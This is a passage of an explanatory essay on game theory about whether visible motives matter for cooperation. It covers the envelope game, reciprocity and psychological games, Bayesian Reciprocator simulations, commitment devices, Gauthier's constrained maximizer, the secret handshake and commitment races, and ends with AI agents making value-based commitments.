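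Player 2's threat to leave someone who looks and then cooperates can be credible. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes empty threats because it requires each player's strategy to be a best response from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Hoffman and colleagues show that cooperating without looking can meet this standard. In one such equilibrium, after any look or defection, player 1 defects and player 2 ends the relationship at every opportunity. Player 2 then gets 0 by leaving after a look, whereas staying would bring an 80% chance of another round worth −6 to him.

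### What player 2 learns from a look

Suppose player 1 opens an envelope and finds a temptation of 10. Cooperating now is worth only about 7.2 to her, even if player 2 ignores the fact that she looked and she plans to betray him the next time the temptation is high. If she cares only about her own payoff, she will therefore defect. When she looks and then cooperates, player 2 can infer that the temptation was low, but he has no evidence that she would cooperate on the one day in five when it is high. If he continues with a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low, he can expect to lose about 0.9 from then on.

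A player who hasn't looked at the size of a temptation cannot adjust to it, so her cooperation on an ordinary day is evidence of what she would do when the temptation is high. The equivalent check for a program is whether its code ever reads the size of the temptation. If it doesn't, the program acts the same at every level, including levels too rare to appear in any test.

Looking is harmless in two cases. If the high temptation were 4, it would be less than the value of the relationship, and player 1 would have no reason to give in to it. If a betrayal cost player 2 only 3, even a partner who sometimes betrayed him would be worth keeping. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who would gain little from cutting you out of a deal compared with what the partnership is worth, so you need not mind if that partner is calculating. They also point out that voters want politicians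 to calculate the costs of a war to the public, but object when they calculate its effect on their own re-election.

In a variation on the game, the envelope contains the chance that the relationship will continue, so looking means checking whether anyone will be around to return the favour. People who have learned not to look will cooperate even when nobody can reward them, unlike the approval seeker in the earlier two-helpers example.

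None of this requires people to work out the equilibrium. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs, as they might through evolution or imitation, starting from thousands of random mixtures. The populations settled into outcomes corresponding to the three equilibria. Where cooperating without looking took over, some of the second players responded to looking and others only to defection, but the share who responded to looking had to stay above a minimum, which is about 56% with the numbers above.

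The model assumes that player 1 cannot look inside the envelope in secret. Hoffman and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that deliberation often shows, for instance in slow answers or in the questions people ask. Player 2 observes an action, whether player 1 opens the envelope, and infers her reasons from it.

### Personalities that respond to personalities

Player 2 in the envelope game cares only about his own payoff, and wants to know player 1's reasons because they help him predict it. In other models, people's preferences depend on whom they are dealing with. Someone may be glad to help a generous person but unwilling to help a selfish one, even if neither encounter will have later consequences.

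Such preferences are awkward to define. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) explains that a person's type includes their preferences, but those preferences are defined over other people's types, so the definition is circular. Gul and Pesendorfer (2016) addressed this in *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, where a behavioural type consists of a person's observable characteristics and their personality. According to *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), they construct the types from characteristics and a hierarchy of preference responses. Roughly, one can first describe how a person's preferences respond to others' observable characteristics, then how they respond to others' responses, and so on. For instance, a villager might favour neighbours and also favour people who favour neighbours. Gul and Pesendorfer also give a condition under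 which a simpler collection of types is equivalent to part of the full construction.

They use the framework for a model of reciprocity that separates strategic, or instrumental, generosity from true generosity. A small example with invented numbers shows how types can make this distinction. Helping costs the helper 1 and gives the other person 3. (Two people who make this choice at the same time are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section.) There are two types:

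- A selfish person values only their own payoff.
- A reciprocator also values the other person's payoff, at half the weight of their own, if the other is a reciprocator too. Otherwise a reciprocator gives it no weight.

A giver decides whether to help a recipient they know is a reciprocator. If the recipient has no way to repay the help, a selfish giver keeps the 1. A giver who is a reciprocator helps, because ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5 is more than 0. This help is true generosity, and it reveals the giver's type. If the recipient unexpectedly gets a chance to return the favour, they will gladly do so.

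Now suppose everyone knows from the start that the recipient can repay the help. Let *q* be the probability the recipient assigns to the giver being a reciprocator. Repaying is worthwhile if ½ × 3*q* − 1 ≥ 0, so *q* must be at least two thirds. If 80% of givers are reciprocators, selfish givers can help as well, since refusing would reveal that they are selfish. The recipient then learns nothing about the giver from the help, but repays it because 80% is more than two thirds.

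If only half of givers are reciprocators, selfish givers cannot all help, because the recipient's estimate that a helper is a reciprocator would stay at one half and the recipient would not repay anyone. They cannot all refuse either, because help would then prove that the giver was a reciprocator, and a selfish giver could spend 1 to get 3 back. In equilibrium, half of the selfish givers help. Help raises the recipient's estimate to two thirds, and the recipient repays it one time in three, so selfish givers who help break even on average.

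The recipient responds differently to the same help depending on what the giver could expect in return. In this example, help matters only as evidence of the giver's type. If the recipient already knew that someone was a reciprocator who could not help, they would treat that person as well as one who had helped.

### When intentions are part of the payoffs

In a psychological game, payoffs depend directly on what the players believe. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced these games in 1989. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) lists emotions, reciprocity, self-esteem and concern for one's image among the things the approach can describe. The approach suits someone who wants approval, because their payoff depends on what others think of them.

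Matthew Rabin used the approach in a 1993 model of fairness, in which players want to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) measures kindness in a similar way. Row's kindness is the payoff Row expects to give Column, minus the average of the best and worst payoffs Row could have given. In a simple version of the model, each player's total payoff is the ordinary payoff plus θ times the product of the two players' kindness, where θ measures how much the player cares about reciprocity.

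In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row expects Column to cooperate, Row can give Column 2 by cooperating or −1 by defecting. The average is 0.5, so cooperating has a kindness of 1.5 and defecting has a kindness of −1.5. If Column is also being kind by cooperating, Row gets

- 2 + 2.25θ by cooperating, and
- 3 − 2.25θ by defecting.

Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if θ is at least 2/9. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because each player is then repaying the other's unkindness.

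Suppose instead that a rule forces Column to cooperate. The best and worst that Column can do for Row are then the same, so Column's kindness is 0. Row has no kindness to return and defects, getting 3 instead of 2. Column still cooperates, but the action no longer shows goodwill. PrudentBot also defects against a program that always cooperates, but it does so because defecting earns a higher payoff and the other program won't punish it. A Rabin-style player may pass up the same gain when the other player has chosen to be kind.

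Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, looked for a simpler way to include such preferences. In a standard Bayesian game, each player has a type, which describes their private information and beliefs. Payoffs can depend on types, so they can reflect some concern about what others believe. In one of the paper's examples, a student can guess an answer or pass. A right guess gets 5 and a wrong one −5, or −15 if a classmate who knows the answer is present. Passing gets −2. If the two answers are equally likely, guessing averages 0 when the classmate doesn't know the answer and −5 when the classmate does, so the student should guess only in the first case.

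A standard Bayesian game cannot represent a player who wants to surprise an opponent, because its types include beliefs about facts and other types but not about what anyone will do. Bjorndahl and colleagues therefore gave each player an intended strategy and an actual strategy. The intended strategy is part of the player's type, so other players can have beliefs about it. The actual strategy is what the player does, and payoffs can depend on how it compares with what others thought the player intended.

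In an equilibrium, every type must do what it intended to do, and no type must be able to do better by acting differently while everyone's beliefs about its intentions stay the same. In other words, all the players would still want to carry out their intentions if everybody knew them.

A game about bravery shows how this works. A man can be bold or timid, and his friend believes with probability *q* that he intends to be bold. He gets 2 − *q* for being bold and 3(1 − *q*) for being timid. If his friend expects him to be timid, he gets 3 for being timid and 2 for being bold. If his friend expects him to be bold, he gets 0 for being timid and 1 for being bold. Both intentions are therefore equilibria, but he gets more when his friend expects him to be timid.

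Complete transparency can remove an equilibrium that a game would otherwise have. Suppose a player wants to do something that her opponent was certain she didn't intend. If the opponent always knows her type, he knows her intention, whatever it is, so she always prefers to do something else and the game has no equilibrium. It does have one if each type of player faces an opponent who mistakes her for another type. Bjorndahl and colleagues give a related game that has no equilibrium even if the player can randomise, whereas an ordinary Bayesian game with finitely many types and actions always has one.

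An intention in these games is a plan of action and not a motive, so knowing it is less useful for prediction.

### Evidence about the future, or something to care about

If player 2 in the envelope game had a guarantee of player 1's future conduct, he would no longer care whether she looks. A Rabin-style player would still care why the other player had acted, even with nothing left to predict. These are separate reasons for responding to motives, and the first does not support the second.

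*Positive reciprocity when motives are ambiguous* (Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to isolating the second. A first mover could keep a sum of money and leave the second mover with nothing, or hand over control. If the first mover handed over control, the second mover divided 70 cents, either giving the first mover 50 and keeping 20 or giving 20 and keeping 50. The second mover's choice ended the game, so there was no future conduct to predict.

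In one version, the first mover gave up 70 cents by handing over control and could get back 50 at most, so this could not have been a way to make money. In another, the first mover gave up 35 cents and might have been hoping for 50. In a third, the first mover had no choice and the second mover just divided the money. The experiment had 6,983 participants across all roles, after excluding people who failed attention checks.

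| What the first mover did | Second movers who gave 50 and kept 20 |
|---|---|
| Gave up 70 cents | 59.2% |
| Gave up 35 cents | 50.7% |
| Had no choice | 19.8% |

Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich conclude that people discount kindness that might be self-interested but don't dismiss it. In Rabin's theory, someone who stands to gain from a kind act deserves nothing in return, so the rates in the last two rows should have been the same. The results also count against David Levine's 1998 theory, in which people reward others for being generally altruistic. Levine assumed that nobody values another person's money above their own, so nobody in his model would give away 50 cents to keep 20.

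The first two rows differ by only 8.5 percentage points, much less than the last two do. Whether the first mover had helped at all seems to have mattered more than whether the help was selfless. A first mover who gave up 70 cents also stood to lose more from a selfish response, and some participants may have been reluctant to cause that loss, whatever they thought of the motive.

### Agents that infer motives from actions

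In all the models so far, a player either learns something about another's reasons directly or reasons about them within a single game. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues studied agents that must infer motives from actions. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff multiplied by the probability it assigns to that player also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. It values another player's payoff as much as its own if it is certain that the player is of its own kind, and acts selfishly towards that player if it is certain of the opposite.

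The agent starts by giving each new player a 50% chance of being its own type and divides the rest among the other types in the population. After every action, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, based on how likely each type was to take that action, allowing for mistakes and for what the other player had reason to believe at the time.

This last allowance matters because selfishness and justified retaliation can look the same. Suppose Alice can pay 1 to give Bob 3, and players make errors 2.5% of the time. Alice may be selfish, an altruist or a Bayesian Reciprocator, with a 50% probability of being the last. If she refuses to help Bob at the start, that probability falls to about 2%. If she refuses after Bob has refused to help her, it rises to about 66%, since a reciprocator would also have refused. If she helps Bob after his refusal, she is almost certainly an altruist.

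Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in a setting where no two games were alike. In each game, a player could make various transfers to others, with randomly chosen costs and benefits. They put the agent in populations of ten with selfish and altruistic players, and players tended to copy those who had earned more. With an error rate of 2.5%, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when each pair played at least three games. In series of nine games, it beat the selfish players as long as the error rate was below 30%. It also did well when players met only once, if enough others could watch. In that case it was more sensitive to mistakes in what the watchers saw, and selfish players won once the rate of these mistakes reached 7.5%.

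They also tried it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where its rivals included the best-known simple strategies:

- Tit-for-tat repeats the opponent's last move, and a generous version sometimes forgives a defection.
- Win-stay-lose-shift keeps its last action if it went well and otherwise changes it.
- Forgiver defects once after being exploited and then returns to cooperation.
- Extortion strategies try to secure a larger share of the gains than the opponent gets.

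Players that always cooperated or always defected also took part. The Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common strategy in nearly all the combinations of settings tested. Cooperation among the simple strategies broke down completely when the error rate exceeded 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still did best at two to three times that rate. A player that copies its partner's last move retaliates for every accidental defection, but an agent with a settled opinion of its partner can attribute an occasional defection to error.

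The results show that interpreting actions in terms of motives helps, particularly when past games don't repeat. But the Bayesian Reciprocator observed only actions, so the results don't show that agents need to inspect motives directly.

### Would a long record of actions do as well?

This gives some support to judging partners by their conduct. In the simulations, the Bayesian Reciprocator often identified selfish players after only a few games. Conduct is also informative in the envelope game. With the numbers used earlier, a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low has about an 11% chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting. If player 2 initially thought such a partner and a reliable one equally likely, ten rounds of cooperation would make him 90% confident that his partner was reliable.

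The record is much less informative when serious temptations are rare. If only one round in a hundred brings a serious temptation, an unreliable partner has a 37% chance of a clean record after 100 rounds, and player 2's confidence reaches only 73%. It takes about 300 rounds to reach 95%.

If player 2 waits for a betrayal to find out what his partner is like, he can also expect to lose more from it than he has gained up to then. The condition *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* < 0 means that he loses more from a betrayal than *p*/(1 − *p*) times what he gains from an ordinary round, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the average number of ordinary rounds before the first high temptation. He could rely on other people's experience instead, but then they bear the losses.

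The length of an agent's record matters less than whether it includes situations in which the possible motives lead to different actions. The Bayesian Reciprocator was slow to tell altruists from other Reciprocators in private games, because both started by cooperating. It learned faster when it could watch everyone, since only the altruists kept helping players known to be selfish. PrudentBot tests for the same difference by checking how its opponent treats DefectBot.

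An agent may also control what enters its record, as the approval seeker does by behaving well whenever anyone is watching. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can imitate the Bayesian Reciprocator without behaving like one, and that others would detect an impostor after a few defections. However, the selfish players in their simulations took the higher payoff in each game and never helped in order to gain trust. An impostor who waits for one large opportunity may need to defect only once. Bayesian inference does not protect an observer who assigned zero prior probability to such a motive.

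Someone who defends relying on records of actions could reply that asking how many pages a paper has is also an action, so a complete record would include it. That is a reasonable answer to Hoffman and colleagues, whose second player sees only actions. But the question does not harm the person who wants the paper read. It counts against the colleague only because it suggests something about how the colleague decides.

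## The view that visible motives work as commitments

On the third view, visible motives matter mainly because they earn other people's trust, which benefits the person who has them. They serve as commitment devices, which bind an agent to a course of action in a way that others can see and respond to. For example, a colleague who agrees to proofread papers without asking how long they are will sometimes get a very long one. The habit can still benefit the colleague because it earns trust, as not looking does for player 1 in the envelope game.

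### Commitments that respond to each other

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) credits the economist Thomas Schelling (1956, 1960) with observing that a player can do better by making a commitment. In one game the paper uses to illustrate this, two people want an item that only one of them can have, and each can insist or yield.

| | Column insists | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
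| Row insists | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Row yields | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Row sends an agent with irreversible instructions to insist, and Column finds out before choosing. Column now gets 2 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so Column yields and Row gets 3. Secret instructions would have given Column no reason to yield.

A simple commitment of this kind does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player bound to cooperate gets −1, because the other player does best by defecting. The player needs a commitment that depends on what the other player has committed to, like a shop's promise to match any competitor's price.

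Such promises can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. FairBot involves a similar circularity, which is resolved using Löb's theorem. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by defining each device so that it responds to the opponent's device, not to the opponent's action, and every pair of devices therefore produces exactly one outcome. The devices are also voluntary, meaning that a player can always enter the game without one, and the opponent's device then cannot respond to the action that player chooses.

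In their main example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers always defect. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and defect against everyone else. Lawyers know each other's types. With the payoffs used earlier, the client in each row gets:

| | against a flexible lawyer | against a tough lawyer | against no lawyer, cooperating | against no lawyer, defecting |
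|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tough lawyer | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No lawyer, cooperates | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| No lawyer, defects | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A flexible lawyer does at least as well as the alternatives in every column and better than all of them in the first, so both spouses hiring one is an equilibrium.

The commitment folk theorem generalises this. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, the equilibria of a single collection of voluntary devices produce every possible combination of average payoffs that gives each player at least the minimum the other could hold it to. The theorem goes further than Tennenholtz's result for program equilibrium because it includes outcomes that require the players to coordinate their random choices. In the game over the item, players who randomise independently often both insist or both yield, and if their average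 payoffs are equal, those averages cannot exceed 1.25. Tossing a coin to decide who insists would give each an average of 2.5.

The players can toss the coin themselves. Each signs a contract and encloses a sealed number, either 1 or 2. If the numbers match, Row insists and Column yields, and if they differ, the reverse happens. A player who picks at random averages 2.5 whatever the other picks, so neither can gain by rigging the choice. The proof of the theorem uses the same idea for any lottery. Each player names a lottery, a random number and a fallback action. If both name the same lottery, their two numbers together determine its result. Otherwise, each plays the fallback, chosen to hold the other player to the minimum.

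Visible devices can also carry information. In another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a treasure lies in one of three places, and two people who cannot communicate must meet there to dig it up. One lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. Without devices, they can find it at most two thirds of the time. With devices, each player chooses either a stubborn one, which stays at home, or a flexible one. A flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at home and the flexible one otherwise, they always meet in the right place.

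*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the theorem to players with private information. Conditional commitments can produce all feasible payoffs that give each player at least their minimum and no reason to misreport what they know. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* also lets players reveal their information only if the other side's device meets certain terms. This allows some efficient outcomes that unconditional disclosure does not.

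Kalai and colleagues describe their commitment devices as mathematical constructions that may not be natural in real life, and they leave the study of natural devices to psychology and other fields. A motive is an obvious candidate for a natural commitment device.

### Choosing a conscience

In 1987 the economist Robert Frank asked whether a self-interested person who could choose their own preferences would want a conscience. Suppose guilt takes 2 points off the satisfaction of defecting against someone who cooperates. Defecting then feels like getting 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. A person with this conscience cooperates with anyone they expect to cooperate, and gives up a point of material payoff each time. But if others can recognise the conscience, its owner gets into partnerships worth 2, whereas people without one can partner only with each other and get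 0.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* describes Frank's model as one in which people have some information about each other's types, which leads similar people to pair up, and each pair interacts only once. Success depends on being able to commit and to identify others who have committed. Reputation plays no part, so the argument covers one-off dealings in which a purely calculating partner would cheat.

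The argument allows for some people to end up without a conscience. Suppose an honest person can give up 0.3 points to inspect strangers until they find an honest partner, which leaves them with 1.7 points. Someone who cooperates with a random stranger gets 3*h* − 1 points on average, where *h* is the share of honest people. When that share is above 90%, honest people do better without inspecting, so they stop. Cheats then get 3 points in most encounters, and cheating spreads. When the share is below 90%, honest people inspect, cheats find no victims, and their share falls. The population therefore settles at about 90% honest, where honest people do equally well whether or not they inspect.

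### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Gauthier made a similar argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), but about rational choice. He was replying to the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who asks why anyone should keep an agreement once breaking it would benefit them more. Zenzinger sets out the dispute in *The Resurgence of the Foole*. Hobbes answered that people who break agreements lose their allies, and that a sovereign will punish them. For Gauthier, someone who keeps agreements for those reasons is still a straightforward maximizer, who does whatever benefits them most but takes a longer view, and who would cheat if there were no sovereign and no risk of losing allies.

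A constrained maximizer cooperates with people it expects to cooperate in return, even when it could gain by cheating them, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would. Gauthier claims that a self-interested person has good reason to become a constrained maximizer. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, the payoffs are the same as for the flexible lawyer. Two constrained maximizers get 2 each and every other pair gets 0, so a constrained maximizer never does worse than a straightforward one and sometimes does better.

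Gauthier recognised that people are not transparent, so he assumed that they are translucent, meaning that others can see their dispositions in part. The argument then depends on how often people misjudge each other's dispositions. Let a successful cheat get 1, the victim 0, each of two cooperators *u*₂, and each player *u*₁ if neither cooperates, where *u*₂ is greater than *u*₁. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer deceives and exploits a constrained maximizer.

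1. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability *r*, and gets *u*₂ if they recognise each other and *u*₁ if not. With probability 1 − *r* it meets a straightforward maximizer, and gets 0 if it falls for the deception and *u*₁ if not. Its average is *u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*qu*₁.
2. A straightforward maximizer gets 1 when it meets a constrained maximizer and deceives it, and *u*₁ the rest of the time. Its average is *u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁).
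3. The first average is higher if *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) > *rq*(1 − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*qu*₁.
4. Dividing by *rq*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/[*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating, and the second reflects the danger of meeting cheats. If *u*₁ is one third, *u*₂ is two thirds and half the population are constrained maximizers, the two terms are 2 and 1, so constrained maximizers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be deceived by a cheat. If they recognise each other 60% of the time, cheats must deceive them less than 20% of the time. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in the earlier sections correspond to a *u*₁ of one quarter and a *u*₂ of three quarters, which lowers the required ratio to 2.

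The required ratio also depends on how common constrained maximizers already are. With Gauthier's numbers, it is about 2.1 if they make up 90% of the population and 11 if they make up 10%. It grows without limit as their share approaches zero, so unless deception is impossible, nobody has a reason under this argument to become the first constrained maximizer.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added a case that Gauthier had left out, in which one constrained maximizer recognises another without being recognised, cooperates alone, and is exploited by accident. With Gauthier's numbers this doesn't weaken the argument, since the pair average one half each instead of one third. Franssen's more serious objection is that the calculation may work only for a single rational chooser who joins a population following fixed rules. If everybody is choosing a disposition at once,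 *r* depends on what they all decide, so nobody can take it as given.

Keeping the disposition is also a problem. The philosopher Richmond Campbell pointed out that someone could adopt it, wait for the other player to cooperate, and then drop it. Zenzinger supplies the argument Gauthier would need, that if the disposition is beneficial only when people cannot drop it, a rational person will also give up the ability to drop it. This shows that the ability to bind oneself would be useful, but not that people have it.

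### Binmore's objection and the replies

In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) says that game theorists call this way of thinking the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. Frank and Gauthier both relied on the idea that people reliably give their dispositions away, for instance through involuntary facial expressions. Binmore notes that Charles Darwin considered and rejected this idea, and that any newspaper contains accounts of successful deceit.

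Binmore himself argues that people cooperate because most of life is a repeated game, in which they can punish those who cheat. Slightly more than half of laboratory subjects cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Binmore attributes to habits from everyday life. With practice the habits fade, and in experiments on paying for public goods about 90% of subjects end up contributing nothing. This is good evidence against a fixed disposition to cooperate with everyone. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people are constrained maximizers, who would also stop cooperating if they could not tell who would cooperate in return.

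Gauthier's formula allows for the successful deceit reported in newspapers. Such deceit shows that *q* is above zero, but the argument needs only a high enough ratio of *p* to *q*. Binmore's objection therefore depends on how well people can read each other, which neither the formula nor newspaper reports can settle.

People can also learn one another's motives through repeated interaction, without reading faces. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, cite theorems from the early 1990s showing that, under certain conditions, players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule come to hold accurate beliefs about each other's preferences. But Binmore can reply that selfish people can cooperate anyway when they meet repeatedly. Frank's and Gauthier's arguments add most to his when people meet only once,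 and in those cases the arguments depend on people having some other way to see motives.

### Which visible motives would spread?

People don't choose most of their motives, so economists have also asked which ones natural selection or imitation would favour. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, people act on their preferences, their actions determine their material payoffs, and preferences that bring higher payoffs become more common. A preference for something other than material success can therefore spread.

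Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives the example of two people who fish in the same lake. A person who puts in effort *x* while the other puts in *y* gets (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*², since each one's effort leaves fewer fish for the other. If both care only about their own catch, each chooses an effort of 4 and gets 16. Now one becomes spiteful and chooses their effort to maximize their own payoff minus half of the other's. The other sees this, expects heavier fishing and cuts back to about 3.87, while the spiteful one raises their effort to about 4.52. The spiteful one gets about 16.02 and the other about 14.98. Spite can therefore invade a population of people who care only about their own success, as long as others can see it and adjust.

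Two spiteful people do worse, with about 14.8 each, so spite this strong becomes less advantageous as it spreads. Alexandre Possajennikov worked out which degree of concern for others is stable when people can see each other's preferences. If each unit of the other person's effort changes the return on one's own by *k*, the stable weight on the other person's payoff is *k*/(2 − *k*). In the lake, *k* is −½, so the stable weight is −0.2. If each person's effort helps the other and *k* is ½, the stable weight is one third, which is mild altruism. Both motives spread because of how they make the other person act.

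| Payoff per person | Everyone selfish | Everyone has the stable motive | Best equal payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts hurt each other (*k* = −½) | 16 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Efforts help each other (*k* = ½) | 44.4 | 46.9 | 50 |

Making motives visible thus helps everyone in the second case and harms everyone in the first.

### The secret handshake

Possajennikov allowed only preferences that add some multiple of the other person's payoff to one's own. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed every possible preference and got a much more hopeful result, that a stable outcome must be efficient if people can see each other's preferences. If they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and every strict equilibrium (one in which a player who switches does worse) is stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is therefore stable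 when preferences are hidden but not when everyone can see them.

The argument for efficiency is known as the secret handshake, after a 1990 paper by Arthur Robson.

1. Suppose that everyone in a population defects and gets 0.
2. A few mutants appear who are indifferent between all outcomes. Every action is equally good in their eyes, so they can defect against the original residents and cooperate with each other without going against their preferences.
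3. Against residents, mutants get 0, just as residents do. Against each other, they get 2.
4. If mutants make up a share *ε* of the population, they average 2*ε* and residents average 0, so the mutants spread.

Mutants can invade any inefficient population in this way, by acting like residents when they meet a resident and doing something better among themselves. This works only if they can recognise each other. If nobody can see anyone's preferences, a mutant who cooperates will usually be matched with a resident and get −1.

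The mutants don't have to recognise each other often. Suppose that each of two mutants independently recognises the other with probability *s*, and defects if it doesn't. Sometimes only one of them will cooperate, but its loss of 1 is smaller than its partner's gain of 3, and the two average 2*s* each. This is above 0 for any positive *s*, and Dekel and colleagues found that even the slightest observability can make an inefficient strict equilibrium unstable. The handshake works with so little information because a mutant never mistakes a resident for another mutant. In Gauthier's terms, *q* is zero, so his condition holds for any positive *p*. Visible motives can therefore work as commitments even when agents often fail to recognise them, but deception about motives is a much greater problem.

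*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, in its 2026 version, models people who choose their partners. If they can see each other's preferences, two types do well. The first type puts efficient play ahead of personal gain. The second, parochial type values only dealings with its own members and tries to maximise the joint payoff in those. When people cannot see preferences directly, the first type can lose its advantage, because a new partner might be of another type and play differently. Parochial people still do at least as well as any rival type. They get no satisfaction from other partners, so they lose nothing by leaving them and end up with each other. This is another reply to Binmore, since the sorting makes types recognisable without anyone having to read faces. But the model assumes that people can change partners freely until nobody wants to move, and it explains cooperation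 only within the group.

### The cost of a complicated motive

DiGiovanni and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, think the handshake argument's conclusion is too strong because it ignores the effort that complicated strategies require. A mutant has to identify its opponent and choose between two ways of playing, while a resident who always defects doesn't have to think. Suppose this extra thinking lowers the mutant's payoff by *c*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mutant now averages 2*ε* − *c*, and residents still average 0. If *c* is 0.01, mutants die out unless they make up more than half a percent of the population. Any positive *c*, however small, stops a mutant that is rare enough, so an inefficient population can be stable, though a larger group of mutants arriving together can still invade it.

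The same reasoning suggests that visible altruism and spite may not be stable. Earlier models assumed that everyone responds rationally to the other player's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues added players who simply take a fixed action, and found that altruism and spite were no longer the only stable possibilities. If responding rationally reduced a player's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game was to always play the ordinary equilibrium action.

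People play many different games, however, and keeping a separate habit for each one is also burdensome. A single motive can guide a person through all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten playing two versions of the effort game, one in which effort helped the other player and one in which it hurt them, and penalized strategies slightly for each separate setting they used. When the penalty was high enough, populations settled on a single degree of altruism or spite for both games. Total payoffs were then at their highest if the harmful game made up no more than 70% of play, but close to their lowest if it made up 90%.

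The penalty for each setting had to be up to 150 times the penalty for responding rationally. DiGiovanni and colleagues admit that this might look unrealistic, but argue that people acquire the ability to reason once, whereas they have to keep learning new habits. If they are right, this explains why a motive would be a natural commitment device. A lawyer's instructions or a contract can cover one game at less expense, but someone who faces hundreds of games needs something more general.

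### Races to commit

The player who commits first in the game over the item gets 3 and leaves the other with 2, so both want to be first. Suppose that each can either commit to insisting before finding out what the other has done, or wait. If both commit, they collide and get 0. If only one does, the other gives way. If neither does, they toss a coin and average 2.5. If the other player commits early with probability *c*, committing earns 3(1 − *c*) on average and waiting earns 2*c* + 2.5(1 − *c*). The two are equal when *c* is 0.2, so in equilibrium each player commits early one time in five. They collide in 4% of games and average 2.4 each, slightly less than if neither could commit early. If each lost 10 in a collision, they would commit early less often, but still 4% of the time.

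Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI, called this the commitment races problem in 2019. The players have a reason to bind themselves before they know much about each other, which is when they are most likely to make a disastrous mistake.

One defence is to ignore other people's commitments. The spiteful fisher in Alger's example gains only because the other fisher cuts back. Against someone who keeps their effort at 4 whatever happens, the spiteful fisher would get 15.75, less than the 16 they would get without spite. DiGiovanni and colleagues included fixed actions in their model because a player who always responds rationally to visible preferences can be exploited.

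Ignoring commitments is also a commitment, and it can collide with the commitment it is meant to defeat. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, hoping to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other becomes a threat-ignorer, because that is the only way to stay free. In a momentary lapse, the first then threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition one had good reason to adopt, the second is rational to ignore the threat, even though both will die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised the principle behind it.

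Conditional commitments are a better defence. If both players sign the contract with the sealed numbers, neither has to be first. But the commitment folk theorem allows many contracts, and the players may race to choose among them. Row could commit to a lottery that lets Row insist nine times in ten, and to punishing Column for signing anything else. Column would get 2.1 by agreeing and at most 1.2 by refusing, so it would do better to agree. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a high degree of coordination, and suggest that players could talk before they sign, but talking will help only if neither player has already made a commitment.

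### Commitments in terms of values

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to negotiate contracts and take part in diplomacy for people. They worry that agents which pursue only their own side's preferences will often fail to cooperate. Earlier proposals had such agents reveal their source code or utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes). Edelman and colleagues propose that agents built on language models should make commitments to each other in terms of values.

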